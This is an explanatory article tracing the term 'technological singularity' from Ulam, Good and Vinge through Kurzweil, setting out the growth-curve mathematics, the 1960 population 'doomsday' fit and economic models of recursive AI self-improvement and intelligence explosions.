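# What the technological singularity means, and whether the term is still useful

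## Where the term came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology, usually artificial intelligence, changes the world so fast or so deeply that familiar ways of describing it stop working. People who use the term agree on little else. Some mean growth that becomes infinite. Others mean machines that build better machines, a date past which nobody can forecast, or the point at which people no longer understand AI systems' decisions. In 2026 several prominent people in the AI industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, declared that the singularity had already begun. Whether they were right depends on which event they meant, and the term may no longer refer to a single event.

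Four other terms come up in nearly every discussion of the singularity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all of those tasks. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, accelerating rise in machine ability that might follow. None of these is a synonym for the singularity, though writers often use them that way. An AGI could exist for years without improving itself, and a superintelligence could in principle come out of slow, ordinary human research without an intelligence explosion.

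### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, in the simplest case because it has no value there. The standard example is 1/x. At x = 1 it equals 1, at x = 0.1 it equals 10, at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000, and it keeps growing as x shrinks towards zero. At zero it has no value, because no number multiplied by zero gives 1. Infinity is shorthand for this growth without limit, not a value the function reaches.

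Now let x be the number of years left before some date. The same formula then describes a quantity that grows without limit as the date approaches and has no value on the date itself. An exponential curve has no such point, because something that doubles every two years is still finite on every date, however large it becomes.

Physicists use the word "singularity" for places where a theory gives infinite answers. In general relativity, for example, a large enough mass can collapse into a black hole with a point of infinite density at its centre. Many physicists take such infinities as a sign that the theory no longer applies there, and that a better one would give a finite answer. The Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, explains the metaphor of a technological singularity by quoting Stephen Hawking's line that at the singularity "the laws of science and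 our ability to predict the future would break down".

A black hole also has an event horizon, the boundary from inside which no light escapes. The horizon hides the interior from a distant observer, while the laws of physics fail at the singularity, in the centre. Writers on technology have tended to use "singularity" for both ideas, the breakdown and the barrier that hides it.

### The founding texts

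The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in one sentence of an obituary for John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who wrote it, had been von Neumann's friend for 25 years. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about how technology and people's way of life were changing faster and faster. The trend seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

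Ulam's single sentence on the subject gives no date or mechanism. It does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata and Ulam described that work a few pages later. In his account, technology in general brings the way people live to an end. The sentence before it supports this reading, since it describes von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind".

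It is unclear who chose the word "singularity", because Ulam put the remark about the human mind in quotation marks but paraphrased the conversation. There is also some reason not to rely too heavily on the phrasing. When Ulam (1957) sent a first draft of the article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, he explained that he had written it "in haste" to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes.

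"Essential singularity", the phrase in Ulam's memoir, is also a technical term in complex analysis. At a pole, such as that of 1/x at x = 0, the size of the function grows towards infinity. Near an essential singularity, such as that of e^(1/z) at z = 0, the function has no limit, finite or infinite, and in any neighbourhood of the point it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. One page later, Ulam described von Neumann's political forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. No such extension can reach an essential singularity. If Ulam chose both phrases with the mathematics in mind, the 1958 remark was about extrapolation failing and had little to do with infinite growth. But he may have meant "essential" in the everyday sense, and the memoir doesn't show which he intended.

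Seven years later the British statistician I. J. Good made a much more specific claim, and he made it about machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that follows is short:

1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
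2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's definition is stricter than his argument needs. It requires superiority in all intellectual activities, a higher bar than superintelligence as defined above, but steps 2 and 3 require superiority only in designing machines. A machine that designed machines better than every engineer would be enough, even if it wrote poetry badly.

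Good published an earlier version of the idea in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), where he imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They could then educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage. By 1965 he was describing an explosion of intelligence instead, a version that is better known but harder for an outside observer to measure.

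Good thought that building such a machine would require knowing more about the human brain or human thought, and he offered a theory adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that thinking rests on assemblies of brain cells. He expected this theory to make the first machine's behaviour "partly explicable". Machines would design the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But the explosion in his argument does not depend on whether anyone understands the machines. If anything, his condition that the machine be docile assumes some understanding, since people would have to understand its instructions for controlling it.

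Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, applied Ulam's word to something like Good's machine. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983, the magazine *Omni* published a piece of about 900 words that Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

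In the *Omni* piece, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". Of all the lines in the founding texts, that last one comes closest to defining the singularity by what people can understand. Vinge's evidence for it, though, was that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between, so that the later world "remains intelligible". The passage is about how hard it is for a writer in the present to imagine the whole future world, and it doesn't discuss whether people could follow the reasoning behind a machine's decision.

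Ten years later Vinge set the idea out at length in a talk at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named the cause as the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he listed four ways in which this might come about:

- People may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
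- The connection between people and computers may become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only one of the four routes is an AI project in the usual sense. Vinge thought the routes through human-computer teams might well be easier, because the hardest parts of intelligence to develop had already evolved in people. The first three routes depended on better hardware, so he based his forecast on the steady progress of hardware. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open in 2026. He expected "the human era" to end shortly after that intelligence was created.

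Vinge was less certain than his dates suggest. He reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, which could leave computers short by as much as a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this second group was right, the singularity might never happen, and the sign would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work.

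Vinge's account of what follows includes Good's loop and adds an argument about speed. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can run what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those simulations faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals, and would create even more intelligent minds in even less time. He therefore defines the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", where the models are people's expectations of how the world works. *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview with Vinge, explains that the word was chosen because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", so both descriptions are about forecasting.

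Vinge distinguished his idea from those of both predecessors. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity"; without it the world would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought Good had described runaway machine intelligence but not its worst consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The three accounts therefore treat some cases differently. A drug that made people far cleverer than anyone alive today could bring on the singularity by Vinge's fourth route, but Good's argument would not apply because it starts from a machine. A century of ordinary invention that transformed how everyone lives without producing a mind above the human level would fit Ulam's sentence, but Vinge explicitly ruled it out.

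The 1993 essay touches on incomprehension. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ in kind, and he asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of thinking. A longer text of the talk, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), describes a future in which people have obedient superhuman servants and live in "a new universe we never really understood". Later writers could build a definition on remarks like these. But Vinge used the dog to argue about what the world after the singularity might be like, and the servants to illustrate an unusually happy version of it. He had already defined the event itself by the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the failure of old models.

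### How the definitions ran together

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the term with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The book describes a coming period in which, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) paraphrases him, exponential technological change transforms human life beyond recognition. This is closer to Ulam's idea than to Good's because it concerns how technology as a whole changes human life.

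Summaries written since then tend to treat all of these as one idea. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, is a typical example. Written for the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the paper describes Good's intelligence explosion and says later authors called it the "technological singularity", citing Vinge and Kurzweil. This is roughly half right for Vinge, who borrowed Good's loop but also allowed routes that involve no machine designer. It replaces Kurzweil's claim about technology in general with one about AI design.

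The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes even more in one definition: technology radically transforming society, AGI outpacing human intelligence, and "the transition to posthumanity". Its quotations add other meanings. In a 1989 story by M. Stiegler, the singularity is a time when change comes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. A *New Yorker* writer in 2011 took it to be the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind, "if not stronger". That sets the threshold at parity, which Vinge had treated as the step before the singularity.

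Quotations sometimes lose a condition as they are repeated. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a page on organism.earth, ends Good's best-known sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make", without marking the cut. This removes the proviso about docility, and with it Good's warning. The same page credits Good with saying that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way". That sounds much like Vinge, but for Good it is a consequence of the explosion, not part of its definition.

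Even Vinge read his own meaning into the source. In the 2001 interview he said that von Neumann had expected technology to become so advanced "that the situation would be unknowable", and that his own view was similar in this respect. Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue as they were, and his sentence doesn't mention what anyone could know.

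## Definitions based on a growth curve

The most literal definition uses the word "singularity" in its mathematical sense. Some quantity, such as population, economic output or the ability of machines, follows a formula with a finite-time singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity at a definite date. The growth rate has to keep rising quickly enough as the quantity gets bigger, so fast growth alone does not produce a singularity.

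### The growth equation

One equation covers the main cases:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, a sets the overall pace, and b sets how strongly the growth rate depends on x. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^b, which people usually quote as a percentage a year. If b = 0, the growth rate is constant and x grows exponentially, as with compound interest. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises as x rises.

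In that second case, the solution from a starting value x0 is

x(t) = (x0^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks steadily with time and eventually hits zero. The power outside it is negative, so finding x at that moment would mean dividing by zero. This happens at

t* = 1/(a·b·x0^b)

Suppose x0 = 1 and a = 0.05 per year, so x starts growing at 5% per year whatever the value of b.

| Years from start | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
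|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 4 | infinite |
| 39 | 7.0 | 1,600 | – |
| 40 | 7.4 | infinite | – |
| 100 | 148 | – | – |

With b = 0, x doubles every 13.9 years. With b = 1, the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5 and the next 2.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. With b = 0.5, the doubling times shorten more slowly (11.7 years, 8.3, 5.9), and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years.

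The three curves are hard to tell apart for the first decade, and historical statistics are often too rough to reveal the difference. Even a tiny b produces a singularity, although with b = 0.01 the curve takes 2,000 years to reach infinity. Anyone with limited, noisy data will therefore struggle to rule out a finite-time singularity and can only show that it must be far off.

### The population that was due to become infinite in 2026

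This kind of curve has been tested most fully on world population. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought a human population might instead grow faster as it got larger, because people communicate and form coalitions and so might get better at feeding and protecting themselves. This would make b positive in the equation above.

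They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The power is so close to 1 that the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left, a curve known as a hyperbola. (It corresponds to b = 1.01.) The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7%, which is impressive for a span of nearly two thousand years. The decimals in 2026.87 give 13 November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so naming the day was hardly serious. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained to its readers that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population.

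The real population stayed above the curve for about three decades. Stuart Umpleby's bibliography of the debate lists a 1987 article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still above the curve in 1994, halfway to that date, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it began to fall short around 1993. Other accounts date the departure from the curve much earlier, with *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) putting it at 1960 and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) in the late 1970s.

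Much of this disagreement probably comes from the difference between a population's size and its growth rate. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years left, which is 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate stopped rising well before it reached 3.7%. But by then the population was larger than the curve predicted, and it stayed larger until the 1990s.

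After that, the gap widened rapidly. The formula gives about 11 billion people for 2010, when the actual population was about 7 billion. For 1 July 2026, it gives more than 470 billion, growing at over 250% a year. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), based on United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion for the same day, growing at 0.83% a year.

The main reason is that people had fewer children. The average number per woman worldwide fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, and IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The *Science* article had said that holding the population steady would mean halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. According to the article, this would take a deliberate control mechanism, which it called a "peoplo-stat". Birth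 rates fell by about that much without a worldwide mechanism. The population is still rising because large generations are now reaching childbearing age and because people live longer. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* re-examined the claim with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was hyperbolic for part of that time. When b = 1, 1/N falls along a straight line and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. From about 1700 the data follow such a line, which points to 2030, only a few years from the date predicted in 1960. In the 21st century they bend away from it before reaching zero. His longer paper, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), adds that the hyperbola does not apply before 1700,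 when growth was much slower, so von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted one formula to two different periods.

The *Science* article attributed population growth to communication between people. Yakovenko attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because population and the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide moved together from 1700 to 2000. Both explanations can produce the same curve, so a good fit doesn't show which is correct. Yakovenko also predicts a population peak in 2030 instead of a singularity. That is hard to reconcile with the United Nations projection, or with a population that is still growing by 0.83% a year.

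A more general problem with such a formula is that it can rest on an approximation that fails before the formula reaches infinity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same hyperbola from a growth rate proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the size of the population and K is the strength of the feedback. The derivation replaces e^(Ky) with 1 + Ky, which is accurate only while Ky is much smaller than 1. Near the singularity y is enormous, so the approximation no longer holds. Restoring e^(Ky) doesn't remove the infinity, since it makes growth even faster. Real population growth slowed because parents chose smaller families, a factor that neither version includes.

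### Kurzweil's exponential

The best-known growth argument for the singularity uses an ordinary exponential. Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next. His main evidence is the amount of computing power a dollar buys, which he plots from 1939 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the points lie roughly on a straight line. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in 2024, Kurzweil calculates that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or about one every sixteen months.

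In his account, Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, is only one stage of this trend. The trend began before transistors existed, and he expects other technologies to continue it when transistors reach their physical limits. This step matters to the argument because any single technology eventually stops improving. But he is generalising from a few past replacements, and the curve doesn't guarantee that the next one will arrive on time.

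Kurzweil's forecast has three main stages:

- By 2029 an AI system will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's.
- During the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of a person's mind will then provide thousands of times more capacity than the biological part.
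- By 2045 this will have extended human minds "many millions-fold".

By the singularity, Kurzweil means the last stage, in which people merge with AI so that it becomes "an extension of ourselves" and not a competitor. This differs greatly from Good's event, in which machines leave human intelligence far behind. Cheap computing would make the artificial part of a merged mind affordable, but someone must still build the connection to the brain, and Kurzweil relies on progress in nanotechnology for that. The price of computing could therefore stay on trend to 2045 without people merging with AI.

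The standard objection is that an exponential curve has no special point. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (summer 2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth said that wherever people stand on the curve, it looks "impossibly steep" ahead and "irrelevantly flat" behind. He therefore thinks it is a very bad idea to treat the feeling of being at a critical moment as evidence that the moment is critical.

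He is mathematically right, because moving along an exponential by any number of years multiplies every value by the same constant, so the curve looks identical after rescaling. People in 1975 could have drawn the computing curve up to their own year and seen it shoot upwards at the end. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's claim that "in the early 2020s we entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", and his own graph shows a straight line with no such part.

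Kurzweil had already conceded part of this point two years before Seth made it. He writes that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and does not suggest that rates of change will become infinite, because "exponential growth does not imply infinity". He chose 2045 because he expects the trend to have multiplied human intelligence by millions by then. This answer works within limits, since a curve with no special point can still reach a threshold that someone has chosen for other reasons.

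But the definition then depends entirely on the threshold, and Kurzweil's threshold is vague. At one doubling every sixteen months, a tenfold change in the threshold moves the date by more than four years. Nothing in the trend makes a millionfold increase the singularity and a hundred-thousandfold increase only a step towards it.

### Crossing a line or reaching infinity

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) defines a weak and a strong singularity. A weak singularity happens when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one happens when machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. Kendiukhov prefers the strong version because people can measure intelligence in many ways and will disagree about when a machine has passed a human. A quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold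 anyone might choose, so the disagreement no longer matters.

His model combines the two kinds of growth described above. While people do the engineering, the level of AI grows exponentially. Once AI matches its engineers and replaces them, b jumps from 0 to 1. In his example, the level of AI is measured by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and the human brain starts 100 times ahead. Machines catch up after ten years. The formula for t* then gives another 2.2 years until the level of AI becomes infinite, so the strong singularity occurs about 12 years after the start.

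Kendiukhov makes clear that these numbers are not a forecast. He argues, though, that the timing is not very sensitive to the size of the human lead, because each factor of ten adds less than five years. But the estimates he cites for the brain's computing power run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 calculations per second, a range of more than eleven factors of ten, which could shift the timing by nearly six decades. If the lowest estimate is right, the supercomputer he uses for comparison had overtaken the brain before he wrote the paper. The weak singularity would then already have been over by this measure, which suggests that the measure is a poor stand-in for intelligence.

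The strong definition has the opposite problem, because on a strict reading the event cannot happen. Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits prevent AI from reaching an infinite level, but he defends the infinity as an idealisation. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat a mathematical singularity as the sign of an abrupt "change of regime". This is a reasonable way to use such models, but it does not establish what the new regime will be. In the population case, hyperbolic growth gave way to slower growth.

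His claim that a strong singularity would bring every other kind with it is also too broad. It holds for any definition that sets a threshold on the same quantity. Extending it to Kurzweil's merger, or to Ulam's idea that human affairs could not continue as they were, requires a further argument about what a very large amount of machine intelligence would do.

### The economists' versions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion in output. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite at a finite date, and only this type is a finite-time singularity in the sense used here.

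The first type is easy to overlook, because it seems that a growth rate which rises for ever ought to reach infinity eventually. Kendiukhov's paper happens to contain an example, in which

dA/dt = k·A·ln(A)

and ln(A) is the natural logarithm of A. The growth rate, k·ln(A), rises as A rises, but so gradually that A never becomes infinite. If k is 0.05 a year, the growth rate itself doubles every 13.9 years. An economy growing at 5% today would grow at 10% in fourteen years and at more than 700% in a century, and its output would still be a finite number. Kendiukhov notes that Kurzweil's own estimates support a curve of this form. If so, even Kurzweil's faster-than-exponential growth has no date on which it becomes infinite.

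The difference between the two types might not matter much to people living through such growth, since an economy that grows sevenfold in a year would overturn ordinary life whether or not its growth curve has a vertical asymptote. But it matters a great deal for a definition, because only the second type gives a date for the singularity.

Models with explosive growth have never been popular with economists. Kendiukhov says this is because there was little evidence for them and because they need production without diminishing returns. When returns diminish, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, which holds b down. Some models get around this by combining two factors. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and better technology supports proportionally more people, then technology grows in proportion to its own square. This gives b = 1, although neither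 factor would grow explosively alone. But Aghion, Jones and Jones stress that tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold back the whole economy, however fast everything else advances.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for signs of a singularity in economic data. He argued in 2015 that growth driven by computing should show up in ordinary statistics, for example as faster productivity growth and a larger share of income going to the owners of capital. Kendiukhov writes that the results tend to show that the singularity is not near. Nordhaus used "singularity" to mean a large acceleration of growth, and he did not distinguish curves that reach infinity from curves that only get steeper. This makes his tests more useful, because economic data can show an acceleration but never infinite growth. His data ended before today's AI systems existed, so his results are good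 evidence that computers had not set off explosive growth by 2015, but weak evidence about 2026.

### What the growth definition can be tested against

A growth definition can be tested, once its user names the quantity, by checking whether the growth rate rises as the quantity rises. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Kendiukhov suggests that an upward bend away from that line could be a sign of an approaching finite-time singularity. For the b = 1 case, Yakovenko's plot of the reciprocal is more precise, because a straight line on it reaches zero at the supposed date.

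Passing such a test is weaker evidence for a singularity than it seems. World population passed it for most of three centuries, and fits made 65 years apart gave dates within four years of each other, but the singularity did not come. Failing the test is more informative. Once growth stops accelerating, as population growth did in the second half of the twentieth century, the data no longer support the predicted date, even if the total stays close to the fitted curve for decades.

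For AI, the harder problem is what to put on the vertical axis. Computing power per dollar has a long record, but it measures what goes into AI, not what AI can do. Economic output also has a long record, but it may respond late. Machine intelligence is the quantity most people care about, but it has no agreed scale, and changing the scale can turn an exponential into a hyperbola or the reverse. For example, if x grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. A claim that intelligence is growing hyperbolically therefore depends on the chosen scale as well as on the machines.

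None of these equations contains a term for what people understand. Output could explode even if engineers understood every AI system involved, and people could lose track of how AI systems reach their decisions even if the economy grew at 2% a year. Kurzweil comes closest to connecting the two when he says he chose the metaphor because it captures "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift". But he means that people with today's brains can't comprehend the shift as a whole, and he expects enhanced minds to keep up with it.

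## Definitions based on machines that improve themselves

A growth curve shows how fast something rises but not why. In definitions that descend from Good's 1965 argument, the cause is machines taking over the work of designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this as the core sense of the word. He sets aside a looser sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences, and a stricter one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite.

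### A threshold and a process

Good combined a threshold, machines surpassing human intelligence, with a process, machines improving their successors ever faster, because he expected reaching the threshold to start the process. Many later writers have done the same, but either could happen without the other.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth improbable, because people might have to program much of that AI themselves, "painfully". Machines would then be more intelligent than any person but still improve at an ordinary pace.

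Chalmers points out that the process could also start well below the threshold, with a system far less intelligent than a person overall, provided that it could design a slightly better system, which could then do the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a related case. It separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. In the model, the narrow capabilities can accelerate while the broad ones don't. For example, AI systems might keep getting better at writing training code while remaining worse than people at running a hospital.

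The two definitions also need different tests. Testing for the threshold requires choosing the tasks and the people to compare machines with, and Walsh asks whether the relevant person is the average human or the smartest who ever lived. Testing for the process requires a record of how fast AI improves and some way to tell how much of the improvement comes from AI, but no comparison with people.

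### The premise Good left out

Good's argument starts from a machine that can design a better one. For this to lead to an intelligence explosion, every later machine must be able to do the same, and the argument also needs a premise about the size of the gains. Walsh shows why with an example in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before. If the first gain is half the original machine's intelligence, the next is a quarter of it and the next an eighth. Every machine designs a better one, for ever, but no machine is ever twice as intelligent as the first.

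Chalmers supplied one. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

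"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so the timetable allows far more time than Good's. Each premise also assumes that no obstacle, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities.

His case for premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods are hard to extend. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but people can't produce geniuses by getting better at it, and a more accurate copy of a human brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks easier to extend, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

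Good's argument depends on premise 3, which in turn depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thought that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. He later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had concentrated on it.

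His evidence for the thesis is thin. He notes that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to make the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also thinks the argument confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are right, and they leave the thesis with little historical support, though they don't refute it.

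Even if the thesis is true, it does not imply the process defined above. Gains of 10% per generation, at equal intervals, give ordinary exponential growth. For progress to get faster, the intervals must also shrink. Chalmers treats this as a separate idea, the "speed explosion": if human-level AI systems design computer chips, faster chips speed up the systems, which then design the next chips in less time. If each generation ran twice as fast as the last, and so designed the next in half the time, speed would follow the b = 1 curve from the previous section until it reached physical limits.

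Many psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers also restates the argument without the word. This version requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities people care about that rise with it. An explosion in programming ability would therefore matter much less if scientific or political skill did not follow.

### When progress speeds up by itself

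Economists have a standard way to express both the size of the gains and the time they take. The model comes from Charles Jones, whose work on growth explosions came up in the previous section, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI software. Let A be the efficiency of that software, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a system of a given ability. Then

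dA/dt = k·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where L is research effort and k sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same machines. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β = 0, a team of fixed size keeps improving the software by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

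Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that research effort grows in proportion to A because better software gets more work out of the same chips. Putting A in place of L gives

dA/dt = k·A^(1−β+λ)

This is the growth equation from the previous section with b = λ − β. The growth rate is k·A^(λ−β), so it rises with A only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

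The table compares three cases, with λ equal to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. In each case, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Years until software is | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as efficient | 3.7 | 5 | 7.0 |
| 1 million times as efficient | 5.6 | 10 | 20.9 |
| 1 billion times as efficient | 6.5 | 15 | 48.8 |

When r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after seven and a half years. When r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The difference is eventually enormous but very small at the start, with the second doubling taking 5.6 months when r = 1.2 and 6.4 months when r = 0.8.

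Estimates of r, which compare how many times efficiency has doubled with how many times research effort has doubled, fall on both sides of 1. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It also cites figures of 0.8 to 3.5 from the research institute Epoch AI, which looked at several areas of AI. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled every year, though they know this is rough. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than they assumed.

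An r above 1 is also not enough if research effort grows more slowly than A. Cunningham and colleagues measure the link between the two separately, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double effective research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

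*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a model in which an improvement takes time to raise research productivity, and part of its effect may be lost. Because of this delay, a loop can be strong enough to accelerate even if the acceleration is slow to appear.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

The equation covers only software, but AI systems could also improve the chips they run on. Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought describe three feedback loops and expect AI developers to automate them in order. Each type of explosion adds one loop to those in the previous type.

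| Type | What AI systems do | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training data and other software | About 3 months, to train a new model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Also design better chips | Many months, to manufacture the new chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Also build chips and chip factories, using robots | Years, to build the factories | About 90% |

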